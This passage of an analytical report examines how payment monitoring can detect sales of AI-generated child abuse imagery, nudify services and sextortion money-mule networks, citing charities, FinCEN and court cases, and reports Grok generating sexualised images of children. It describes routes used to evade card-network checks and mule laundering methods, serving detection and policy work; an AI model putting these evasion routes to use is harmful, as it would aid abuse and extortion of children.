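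Australian police worry that AI-generated material diverts investigators from finding real children who are being abused, which is a reason not to spend much time on buyers of synthetic images. Nelson's case supports spending that time, though his images were based on real children. The evidence on buyers of fully invented images is only indirect. In a 2021 survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity, 44 percent of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37 percent said they had sought it. Respondents chose to take part, and the survey predates the spread of AI image tools. The results are a reason to look at what else such a buyer has done, but they cannot show how many of the Danish site's customers were dangerous.

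### Sold on the open web, given away on the dark web

Both sellers took money. Many makers of the same kind of material do not, and it is hard to find out how many.

Counts of AI-generated CSAM have risen steeply. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before, and 65 percent of the videos fell into the most severe legal category. AI-generated items were still a small part of the abuse material the charity handled.

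These figures depend heavily on where analysts look. The Danish seller alone had 36,209 images, more than four times the charity's total for 2025, although his count included duplicates. In 2024 the charity found 3,512 images on one dark web site in a single month. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, so they will count some of the most convincing fakes as photographs. The charity cannot see what people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services.

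AI-linked reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children have also grown very quickly. The center flagged roughly 4,700 of its 36.2 million reports in 2023 as involving generative AI, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the US National Association of Attorneys General. A study by the research institute Childlight, covered in International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), puts the number of AI-linked reports at 400,000, which is about 8,400% more than 4,700. Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, received 4,069 reports in the first half of 2026 from people who believed they had come across AI-generated abuse material. None of these figures measures trade, because a report can concern an image that was shared for free.

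The best evidence on trade comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts. On the dark web, people mostly discuss their methods and share the results for free. Makers there want admiration. One had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum, and the analysts note that such makers don't sell their work, "at least openly". On the ordinary web, makers often advertise their images for money and direct buyers to encrypted messaging apps. The charity quotes one advertisement that asked for $88 in cryptocurrency for a collection of videos. Others offered courses in making such images.

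There is no known figure for the share of AI-generated CSAM that is paid for, or for the number of commercial sites that sell it. The analysts' account suggests that a large amount is exchanged for free and that the paid trade is mostly advertised where outsiders can see it. This could make money seem more important than it is, because sellers want strangers to find them and private groups do not.

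### Which steps leave a payment

People can pay at several points between the making of an image and its viewing. The table shows what a bank or payment firm could see at each point.

| Step | Who pays whom | What a firm could see |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a site | Buyer pays seller | Small payments from strangers in many countries |
| Images to order | Customer pays maker | Sums that fit ordinary art commissions |
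| Ready-made collections | Buyer pays seller | One transfer, or a purchase of cryptocurrency |
| Courses | Learner pays seller | Apparently, a fee for online teaching |
| Hosting | Seller pays a hosting company | A routine bill |
| Online image tools | Maker pays a software company | The same charge as other customers pay |

The first four payments go to someone who is committing a crime, at least where the material is illegal. Once police identify that person, they can treat everyone who paid as a suspect. Hosting and software payments go to companies whose other customers are mostly innocent, so a list of those customers is useless to an investigator. The company may be able to see what a customer stores or asks for, and is much better placed than the bank to report them. A payment to a nudify service is more revealing than a payment for other tools, because the service's whole business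 is making fake nudes.

FinCEN found that people suspected of creating or buying illicit AI-generated content often use cryptocurrency or prepaid cards, which would make the first four steps harder to see. A prepaid card bought with cash in a shop puts no name on the payment. Cryptocurrency leaves a public record, but it helps only when investigators know the seller's address. The Danish case suggests caution about how widely FinCEN's finding applies, because at least one of the site's subscribers used PayPal, which holds customers' details, and no firm is known to have reported him. Like many of FINTRAC's indicators, the finding comes from firms' own reports, which may over-represent the prepaid cards that firms already find suspicious and miss €12 PayPal subscriptions.

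Someone who makes images for himself can skip every step in the table. Free, downloadable software runs on a home computer, and the Internet Watch Foundation finds that offenders prefer it to online services. The only purchase is the computer, which he may already own. If he gives the images away, the recipients do not pay either. Banks then have no transaction to monitor, so better indicators or quicker analysts would not help.

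### When there may be no offence to suspect

A suspicious activity report requires a suspected crime or, in the United States, at least a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose. Where the law does not forbid fully synthetic material, selling it may produce no criminal proceeds, so a firm may have nothing to report even if it knows what a customer is selling. Europol said the lack of national legislation made Operation Cumberland "exceptionally challenging for investigators."

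The gap matters less for a bank than for a prosecutor. An analyst who suspects that a customer is buying CSAM seldom knows whether it is synthetic, but a suspicion that it shows a real child is enough to file a report. The decision is harder when a seller openly advertises his images as AI-generated. A Danish analyst who came across the Randers site in the summer of 2023 would have had to judge whether it was illegal, a question the country's highest court settled more than three years later.

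British law has long covered abuse images that look like photographs of children, however they were made, and a 2009 act also forbids possessing non-photographic ones such as drawings. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which the government's collection page dates to 29 April, makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the Act's factsheet. The offence had not yet taken effect in late August, when the official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "Prospective". Once it does, the tool itself would be illegal, so a bank could report payments for it without any evidence of an image.

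**European Union.** In early 2026 there was no uniform EU ban on AI-generated CSAM, and definitions differed between member states. The EU was negotiating a new directive that could criminalise the images across the EU, along with offering AI models designed to produce them. Member states' governments wanted an exemption for personal use. By October, Christel Schaldemose, a vice-president of the European Parliament, told Danish reporters that the EU had adopted a ban on AI tools developed to make this material. Such a ban helps a bank that sees a payment to a supplier of these tools, but it does not settle whether buying or owning the images is a crime in a particular country. That matters for a site like the Danish one, which had subscribers in 19 countries.

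The Internet Watch Foundation counts 45 US states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. Federal prosecutors can use the CSAM laws when an image shows a real child and the obscenity laws when it does not. Colorado's Supreme Court decided that the state's law on exploiting children did not cover a teenager who made fake nudes of real children in 2023 (The Denver Gazette, *Colorado justices decide pre-2025 law did not criminalize AI-generated child porn*, 2025). The legislature closed the gap in 2025, but the change does not apply to that case.

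On 25 August 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, narrowed the law in one respect. It ruled in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accuse of making thousands of realistic synthetic images and sending some to a minor. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that the government cannot punish him for possessing obscene synthetic images in his own home. The judges considered themselves bound by a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home and a 2002 decision that protects sexual images that do not depict an actual child. The charges of making and distributing the images were not at issue. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, from the American child protection group PACT, notes that the judge who wrote the ruling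 also asked the Supreme Court to revisit its guidance, because modern synthetic images are "virtually indistinguishable" from images of real abuse.

The ruling should have little effect on what banks report. It protects possession at home, which gives a bank nothing to detect. Selling the images remains a crime when they are obscene or show a real child, so the seller's income is still suspicious. The personal-use exemption that European governments proposed would work in much the same way. Payment monitoring depends far more on whether the law forbids selling the material and supplying tools for it. The 2025–26 changes in Britain and Europe tighten the law on both, which gives firms more to report.

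### Paying customers and everyone else

Financial crime detection covers organised sale well, in the sense that sales involve payments that police can use. Operation Cumberland went from one arrest to suspects in 19 countries, even though the average customer had spent about €12. A firm is much less likely to notice such a sale unprompted, and neither of the two cases is an example of a firm doing so. Financial crime detection covers almost none of the material that people make privately or exchange for free.

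The Internet Watch Foundation believes there is still a market for people skilled at producing convincing images, but it finds that newer tools require less and less skill. A buyer who can easily make the images he wants has little reason to pay someone like Nelson. However, the charity has also found abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, where users can act out scenarios and ask for pictures. If such services charge for access, card companies would again be able to see some of this activity.

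Payment records cover only some of the people who receive images from a commercial seller. The Danish courts found that the seller had distributed images to numerous people, only partly for profit, and Nelson also gave some of his images away. Investigators who traced every payment would still have missed the people who received free copies.

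## Nudify services and the withdrawal of card payments

Nudify services depend on payment firms more than the sellers described so far do. A man with 273 subscribers can take their money through an ordinary online account, but a site with millions of visitors needs a card checkout, which requires an account with a payment company. The company can refuse or close that account. Here the payment firm monitors the merchant rather than the customer, and the usual outcome is a closed account rather than a police investigation.

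Some of these services work on photographs of children. One company that San Francisco sued ran sites where users could make nudes of adults and children, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites a survey for UNICEF which suggests that fake nudes have targeted 1.2 million children in 11 countries. Extorters also use fake nudes.

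### How a card payment reaches a website

When a customer enters a card number on a website, a payment processor such as Stripe passes the details to an acquiring bank, which collects the money for the merchant. The acquiring bank sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses the payment. The networks seldom deal with merchants directly. They set rules for banks and can fine a bank whose merchants break them, so the acquiring bank and the processor do most of the checks on merchants.

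Before accepting a merchant, these firms have to find out who owns it and what it sells, and they need to check again later because a site can change its business. Adult sites face stricter rules. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required acquiring banks to certify that an adult site documents the age, identity and consent of the people it shows, reviews material before publishing it, and resolves complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven business days. A nudify service can hardly meet the consent rule, since the person in the photograph often knows nothing about it. The biggest services rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-ups in which the customer claims to have consent, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

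A processor or acquiring bank can close a merchant's account on its own initiative or after a complaint from the card network. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, which other banks check before they accept a new merchant. A dropped merchant that applies through a different company may pass this check. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes one of the busiest nudify services, which uses one company to collect customers' money and another to provide the service. A bank that checks only the first company may not learn what the second one does.

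Payment size matters less for detecting a nudify service than for detecting a buyer, because the service's acquiring bank can see all of its takings. A service that charges $10 per sale reaches the American $5,000 reporting threshold after 500 sales.

### What the services earn and who serves them

The best estimate of the trade's income comes from a July 2025 study in Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Lakatos and colleagues reviewed 85 sites and put the income at up to $36 million a year. They worked out this upper limit from outside data because the operators publish no accounts.

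One service claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commission to people who sent it customers, at rates of up to 40 percent of revenue. If that is true, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, mentions a prominent service's claim of the same amount, which Graphika could not verify. Operators have reason to exaggerate when recruiting promoters.

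The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted a wider range of sites than Indicator did, including face-swapping and image-editing tools. It found 181 sites, with about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most give away a few images and then charge, often $10 to $20 a month, and some sell a single image for as little as $1.

Lakatos and colleagues studied 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that customers could log in to 53 with a Google account. Some sites took card payments using PayPal, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payment firm Mercuryo or the messaging app Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary.

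The institute found references to Square on 39 of its 181 sites, to Stripe on about 25 and to PayPal on 20. Visa's name or logo appeared on 19 and Mastercard's on 14. These counts overstate the firms' involvement, because the institute did not check whether the sites could take such payments, and a familiar logo reassures customers even if the site cannot. The institute found no evidence that the payment companies knew what the sites were using them for.

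The institute examined 28 of the sites more closely and found card checkouts that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A customer could see an ordinary Visa page while the site received cryptocurrency. A card network that looked only for merchants selling fake nudes would have trouble finding such a site, because the card payment goes through the intermediary.

### A lawsuit, a letter and new laws

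In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify sites. By June 2025 ten sites were offline or unreachable from California, and one company, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. Some domain registrars had helped Chiu's office take sites down, so the lawsuit worked partly by removing web addresses, which did not require cutting off payments.

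Progress then slowed. By February 2026 the number of closed sites had risen only to 11, and Chiu could say only that they had closed "at least in California". Two of the eight defendants who had received the lawsuit had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more. Courts issue default judgments when defendants don't respond, and collecting on them from a company abroad can be hard.

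Payment companies are much easier to reach. On 22 August 2025 the State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, asking how they find and cut off sellers of deepfake tools and images and asking them to commit to doing more. The letter had 47 signatories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025). The attorneys general argued that payment firms should look for such sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Five of the six companies did not immediately respond to Payments Dive, and there is no known public answer to the letter's questions.

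Two states have since backed the request with legislation. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441*, in effect since 1 September 2025, the person shown can sue anyone who recklessly processes payments for such images while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the person did not consent. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), a victim or public prosecutor can send a company evidence that it is helping to keep a deepfake pornography service running. If the company does not stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped, and a prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation. An analysis for the California Legislature lists payment processors among the intermediaries the law is meant to reach.

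Under California's approach, payment firms don't have to guess what every merchant does, but someone has to send them evidence. Chiu, who sponsored the bill, has said that victims can almost never determine which site made an image, so prosecutors will probably have to send most of the warnings.

Other laws ban the services themselves. Minnesota's ban, the first by a US state, applies from 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The EU's ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make CSAM. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Because the EU's ban on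 intimate images depends on consent, a payment firm still has to judge whether a merchant's customers have the consent of the people depicted.

### Civitai and Grok

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures, lost its card processor in May 2025. Journalists had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of others without consent, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai had already banned some adult content and restricted images of real people to satisfy a payment provider. The provider left anyway, a day earlier than announced, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai said it would offer cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and find a new card processor.

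Later that month Civitai banned all content that depicted real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company as saying that specialist payment firms required the ban before they would continue talks. The ban could affect a lot of material, since researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to reproduce particular people, most of them on sites like Civitai. But people can still run models they downloaded before the ban on their own computers without paying.

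The dispute over Grok, a chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, concerned a much larger business. In the last days of 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the images Grok made over 11 days and found 101 sexualised images of children. It estimated that Grok made 23,000 such images in that period, or one every 41 seconds, according to The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

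On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics called the choice "insulting" and "not effective". On 14 January xAI added safeguards against undressing people in images. Between those dates, everyone who could use the feature was a paying customer, which made the payment firms' position more awkward. The Verge's article argues that card companies had policed abuse material aggressively for years until Grok started producing it. No payment firm is known to have cut off X or xAI, or threatened to.

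These two cases suggest that payment firms treat small companies more harshly than large ones. Civitai lost its processor after it had tightened its rules, while X kept taking payments for a feature that had just produced thousands of sexualised images of children. The difference may have other causes, since X's subscribers also pay for many things unrelated to image generation, and xAI acted within days, whereas complaints about Civitai had been building for much longer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling undressing requests posted on X, though people posted more than 33,000 of them in February. But in June WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes among Grok's public links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

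Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub, one of the world's largest pornography sites, in 2020. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in California let claims go ahead that Visa knew of child abuse material on the site and profited from it. The judge has not found Visa liable, but the case gives payment firms a reason to worry about large merchants as well as small ones.

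The new state laws may widen the gap. California's law covers services whose "primary purpose" is to make sexually explicit fakes, which describes a nudify site but not a general chatbot. The EU's ban is worded more broadly.

### Services that moved instead of closing

Nudify services have not visibly lost users. The available counts cover different groups of sites, so the table can show only rough levels.

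| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ten of the top sites tracked by Indicator | Over 10 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten busiest in the institute's survey | About 54 million |
| October 2026 | The biggest sites on Indicator's 2026 list | Over 38 million |

Indicator's two figures suggest that traffic more than tripled in a year, though they may be based on different lists. The institute's figure for the winter is higher, but its list includes more kinds of tool, so the difference does not mean that traffic has since fallen. One notorious service had nearly 2 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year. Nobody knows how much faster the trade would have grown without the cut-offs.

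Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy when the EU ban took effect. The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

Many services now have other ways to collect money. Besides cryptocurrency, some accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Apple and Google, which both received the attorneys general's letter, therefore still handle some of the money indirectly. Another service recruits individuals to collect payments through their personal accounts on P2P apps and pass the money on. These payments are visible to transaction monitoring again, because the accounts look much like those of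 money mules.

Even a complete withdrawal of card payments would not stop every image. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a picture of a person who did not exist. Six produced a nude for free, and none refused the picture because of its content. These services give away images to attract paying customers, so a lasting loss of income should eventually close them. Until then, a teenager who wants one fake picture of a classmate may not need to pay for it.

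Police and prosecutors have also seized web addresses, which stops free users as well as paying ones. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office reported in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that in September 2026 it took over 12 sites offering sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people. Operators can move to a new address, and the institute found that many already run several sites at once.

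Cutting off payments seems to have changed Civitai most because Civitai had a lawful business to save. It could drop images of real people and still have something to sell. A service that sells only fake nudes can't do that, so it looks for another way to get paid.

### Lawful content and decisions without appeal

The same pressure removes lawful material. Shortly after Civitai's troubles, a rival site restricted pornographic models and posts in general, as well as depictions of celebrities, and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The restrictions also covered images of invented adults, which do not harm anyone in the way a fake nude harms the real person it depicts.

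In July 2025 the online game store Steam removed some adult games to satisfy payment firms, and its smaller competitor itch.io hid all its adult games from search. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had urged payment companies to act over games depicting rape and incest, but itch.io also hid games that depicted neither. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded any restriction, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and banks, not to Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule on damage to its brand. Developers whose games disappeared could not easily tell which company had made the decision, let alone appeal to it.

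Sex workers had faced the same problem earlier. 404 Media reported that in 2024 Stripe dropped a wish-list site many of them used, soon after adding "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses. The site found another processor. A critic told 404 Media that it was "a slap in the face" for Stripe to refuse sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploit their images. Sex workers whom Stripe refuses often end up using services that take a much larger share of their income. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers.

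According to the California Assembly, California Civil Liberties Advocacy raised concerns about the state's law, citing free speech, liability and the scope of enforcement. The technology trade group TechNet also opposed it. The law does not give the accused service a hearing before its processor has to act, and a processor that risks $25,000 per violation will probably drop a doubtful merchant rather than investigate it.

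Campaigners answer that nudify services are an unusually clear target. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations, including the child protection charity Thorn, called for a complete ban because the function "serves no good purpose". The attorneys general said they did not want to interfere with free speech and asked payment firms to enforce policies they already had. Both arguments are persuasive for a site that exists only to undress people in photographs. They are weaker for a game store or an image generator with many lawful users, where the payment firm has to decide which content to allow and its creators have no say.

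## Sextortion payments and what automation changes

Some users of nudify services are extorters. Their victims often send money by phone to a stranger in the victim's own country, who passes it on. A federal prosecution in Delaware has produced an unusually full public account of this route, though most of it is still allegation.

### From a victim's phone to Abidjan

Prosecutors say that a group in Wilmington, Delaware, and Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, demanded about $6.9 million from thousands of people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The victims were mostly young men, and some were under 18. They paid about $1.9 million through Cash App and Apple Pay alone, according to the Justice Department's *Four Delaware Men Charged with International “Sextortion” and Money Laundering Scheme*. The scheme allegedly ran from May 2020 to December 2022, so victims paid an average of about $59,000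 a month through the two services.

The alleged method did not require AI. Members of the group posed as young women, invited their targets to a live video chat and secretly recorded them. They then sent each victim the recording and threatened to show it to his family, friends and employer unless he paid a person they named.

That person was a money mule in the United States. FinCEN summarised the indictment in its September 2025 notice on sextortion. The first two columns below come from that summary, and the third is an inference about who could have noticed.

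| How the victim paid | What the mule did next | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| P2P app | Moved the money to a linked bank account and withdrew cash | The app and the mule's bank |
| Money transmitter | Collected cash at the counter | The transmitter |
| Postal money order | Cashed it | Whoever cashed it |
| Prepaid card | Used the card's number to buy luxury clothes, computers and phones | The card issuer and the shop |

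The mules then allegedly sent cash through a money transmitter to a man in Abidjan, or gave it to a transmitter in New York who arranged a payout in local currency. Other mules shipped the goods abroad.

A $50 payment on this route could therefore appear in three sets of records. The app's records would show one person paying another, the mule's bank records would show a deposit followed by a cash withdrawal, and the transmitter's records would show someone sending cash to Côte d'Ivoire. None would show a threat, and the cash withdrawal breaks the link between the bank's records and the transmitter's. Only the transmitter's records come close to identifying the extorter.

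The number of payments depends heavily on who was paying. A total of $1.9 million would have taken 38,000 payments of $50 or 3,800 payments of $500. Most of the victims were young men rather than boys, so the number was probably closer to 3,800.

The totals grew as the investigation went on. When prosecutors announced the first charges, against two people, in April 2024, the Justice Department's *Delaware Woman Arrested for International Sextortion and Money Laundering Scheme* put the demands at about $6 million and the payments at $1.7 million. By September they had charged six people. The department's *United States v. Hadja Fanta Kone*, a case page last updated in December 2024, lists the charges as pending, and all six are presumed innocent.

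In a related case, Mohamed Diarra of Wilmington pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money for extorters in Côte d'Ivoire over the same 32 months. According to the Justice Department's *Delaware Man Pleads Guilty to Participation in International Sextortion and Money Laundering*, he received victims' money in his own accounts and in accounts he controlled in other people's names. He also let others in the scheme use his accounts and recruited more mules, who moved money at his direction.

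Diarra's plea suggests a warning sign that is missing from FinCEN's indicators. A man who runs several people's accounts may sign in to all of them from the same phone or internet connection, and if he lends out his own account, people may sign in to it from several phones. A P2P payment company can detect these patterns before it knows what the payments are for. FinCEN asks firms to report a suspect's IP address if they know it, which would let its analysts find such links between reports from different firms.

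### The part of the crime within reach

Some mules answer job advertisements for "transaction managers", and extorters recruit others over social media, according to FinCEN. Extorters also use acquaintances from their own country who are in the United States. At the typical fee of 20 percent, the mules in the Delaware case would have kept about $380,000 of the $1.9 million.

American police can arrest money mules much more easily than the extorters who use them. Côte d'Ivoire does not extradite its citizens, so an American court can try an Ivorian extorter's helper in Wilmington but not the extorter. In Michigan, five Americans from Alabama and Georgia admitted laundering money for Nigerian extorters, according to the Justice Department's *All Charged Money Launderers Tied to Nigerian Sextortion Scheme Plead Guilty* (2025).

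The case of a 17-year-old in California shows how long an investigation can take to reach suspects abroad. He paid $150 to stop an extorter from publishing his images, and took his own life in February 2022. A California court convicted a US-based accomplice in 2023 and sentenced him to 18 months in jail, according to the Justice Department. Ivorian police did not arrest one of the alleged launderers until April 2025. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* reported on 4 December 2026 that he had since been sentenced to ten years in prison and three extorters to 20 years each.

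That article reports that nine men have received prison sentences in Côte d'Ivoire over the deaths of three American boys, and that eight more Ivorian defendants were awaiting trial. Nigeria does extradite suspects, and two men it sent to the United States now face charges there. Meta and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, helped the FBI and its partners.

Money mules sometimes say they did not know where the money came from. Afeez Olatunji Adewale, a Nigerian, helped launder money that extorters took from a 20-year-old student in Pennsylvania, who later died by suicide. He told the court he had not known it came from sextortion, and was sentenced to five years in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Nigerian man who laundered money in a ‘sextortion’ scheme* (2026). The Justice Department reported the same sentence for another defendant in the case, whom the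 prosecutor called the "financial middleman".

Adewale's claim could in principle be true, because a payment from a sextortion victim looks much the same to the mule as one from a romance scam victim. A bank may likewise be confident that an account belongs to a mule without knowing which crime the money comes from, so some reports about sextortion are probably labelled as fraud.

Most sextortion investigations do not lead to a prison sentence. According to FinCEN, Homeland Security Investigations received 8,483 tips about sextortion between October 2021 and July 2025, which led it to identify 854 victims and make 232 arrests. By the end of that period 16 people had been convicted, or one for every 530 tips. Some cases were still in progress and several tips can concern one offender, but prosecutions would clearly not keep pace with a large rise in the number of attempts.

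### How much victims lose

The FBI received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and other extortion in 2024, 59 percent more than the year before. Losses totaled $33.5 million, or about $610 per report. FinCEN finds that adults typically pay $500 to $2,500 and minors $10 to $50. The average loss per report is therefore near the bottom of the adult range, though many reports may involve no payment.

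The FBI's total mixes adults with children and sextortion with other threats, so it is a poor guide to how many children pay and cannot show whether AI caused any of the rise. An older FBI count specific to children included more than 13,000 reports in the 18 months to March 2023, with at least 12,600 victims under 18 and at least 20 suicides, according to EconoTimes. By March 2025, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had counted at least 36 teenage suicides since 2021.

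Reported losses are probably well below actual losses. The Delaware group alone allegedly took about $710,000 a year through two payment services, which would be 2 percent of all the sextortion and extortion losses reported to the FBI in 2024. About 50 groups taking that much would account for the entire reported total. It would be surprising if there were so few, since FinCEN describes most extorters as individuals or small groups. A boy who has paid $30 and wants nobody to know also has little reason to file a complaint.

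### Ten warning signs

FinCEN lists five indicators for victims' accounts and five for mules'. A victim may make a series of small P2P payments in round amounts to people he has never paid before, or to someone in a country where he has no connections. He may write a note such as "please stop", typically late at night or early in the morning. He may also uncharacteristically buy several gift cards, or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a stranger's wallet.

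A mule's account receives many payments of a few hundred dollars or less from unrelated people and quickly passes the money on as cash, another P2P payment or cryptocurrency. The other signs are frequent transfers to and from high-risk countries, and money orders from strangers who live far away. The same pattern in a child's account may point to a coerced victim.

Several of these indicators depend on information that a single firm may not have. FinCEN's description of a victim includes what the recipient does with the money next. A payment app can see that if both people use it, but the victim's bank cannot. Similarly, a bank can see that a boy bought four gift cards, but only the card issuer knows that somebody redeemed them in another country.

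Firms have a stronger legal reason to watch the mules than the victims. A boy's four $50 payments fall far below the $2,000 at which a money services business must file a report, so reporting them is voluntary. A mule who receives $50 payments reaches that threshold after 40 of them.

FinCEN's list of high-risk countries needs to be read with care. It ranks countries by where the subjects of suspicious activity reports were located, and the United States comes second, after Côte d'Ivoire and ahead of the Philippines. Many victims evidently pay someone in the United States, and an indicator based on payments abroad would miss those payments. Oddly, Monaco, with under 40,000 people, comes fourth, ahead of Nigeria, and FinCEN doesn't explain why. A rule built on the list would flag payments to Monaco, as well as money that Ivorian families in the United States send home.

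### How many false alarms are tolerable?

The FBI's count of 12,600 children in 18 months comes to about 8,400 a year. The United States has roughly 17 million people aged 14 to 17, so about one in 2,000 of them might become a known victim each year. Suppose a payment app has a million customers of that age and uses a rule that flags half of the victims and 1 percent of everyone else. The rule would flag about 250 victims and 10,000 teenagers who had made ordinary payments, such as buying concert tickets from a stranger, so about one flag in 41 would be correct.

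Many victims never tell the police, so the true proportion is probably higher. Even one in 41 could be acceptable if the only result is a message asking the customer whether someone is threatening him and telling him where to get help.

Wrongly flagging an account as a mule's does more harm, because the usual response is to freeze or close it. Some innocent users also receive small payments from many people and move the money on, such as someone who collects money to buy a football team's kit or a student who sells second-hand clothes and sends the takings to her bank. Speed helps to distinguish these users from mules, since most honest sellers do not empty the account within minutes of every payment. A firm can also check whether the payers are connected to one another, as members of a football team usually are.

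### Too late for a report

Extorters can move from first contact to a threat in minutes, and two of the American boys in the cases above died within hours. A report filed weeks later can only help police find the mule.

The United States has a faster channel for freezing stolen money, though it mostly serves people who have lost a great deal. FinCEN runs it as the Rapid Response Program, asking its counterparts abroad to help freeze the funds. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 392 referrals that year worth $362.6 million, an average of about $925,000 each. Partners froze half of the money. Email fraud against businesses accounted for half of what they froze, and sextortion has no category of its own. The program is unlikely to help a boy who paid $150. His money would also usually have gone to an American account first, where FinCEN's foreign partners cannot freeze it.

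The payment firm is therefore the only institution that might act in time. It can hold a payment that matches the pattern and ask the customer about it. FinCEN advises victims not to pay because paying rarely stops the threats, so holding the money does not usually deprive the victim of a real way to end them. But a boy who believes that money is his only protection may panic if the payment fails without explanation, so the firm has to message him when it places the hold.

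### Counting reports under the new term

FinCEN's key term for sextortion, "FIN-2025-SEXTORTION", should eventually make it possible to count reports of the crime. The fiscal year 2025 figures would not help, because the year ended on 30 September, three weeks after FinCEN introduced the term. Firms filed 4.8 million SARs of all kinds that year.

A later count of reports may not match the number of payments or victims. One $50 payment could produce a report from the victim's bank and another from the mule's app, and a mule who served a hundred victims could appear in a single report. An app that reports only mules will look less active than one that reports every worried teenager, though its reports may be more useful to police.

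### Gift cards and harmless notes

FATF ranks gift cards and similar credit first among the ways victims pay, while FinCEN puts P2P payments to mules first and lists gift cards among the alternatives. The two may be describing different victims, but FinCEN also relies partly on reports from financial firms. A bank is far more likely to report a string of transfers to a stranger than a gift card purchase at a supermarket, so these reports will make P2P payments look more common than they are.

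When a victim pays by gift card, there is no transfer for a firm to examine. He buys the card, photographs the code and sends the picture in the chat, so the bank's record shows only a boy spending $50 in a shop. A cashier who asks why he is buying four cards at once may be better placed to help him than the bank's software.

Payment notes are even less dependable. The large payment provider cited by FATF found that few of its linked payments had a note. FinCEN adds that police increasingly see extorters tell victims to write something harmless or charitable, such as "for orphans". Scanning notes is still worthwhile because a phrase like "delete the photos" can hardly mean anything but sextortion. Searching for such phrases would raise few false alarms, though it would miss most victims.

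Some victims go on to pay a second criminal. FinCEN describes scammers who pose as lawyers, police or recovery experts and charge high fees, promising to retrieve the images. If a firm finds a payment to a so-called recovery service soon after a run of small payments to strangers, it may have found an extortion it missed.

### Where AI has entered the crime

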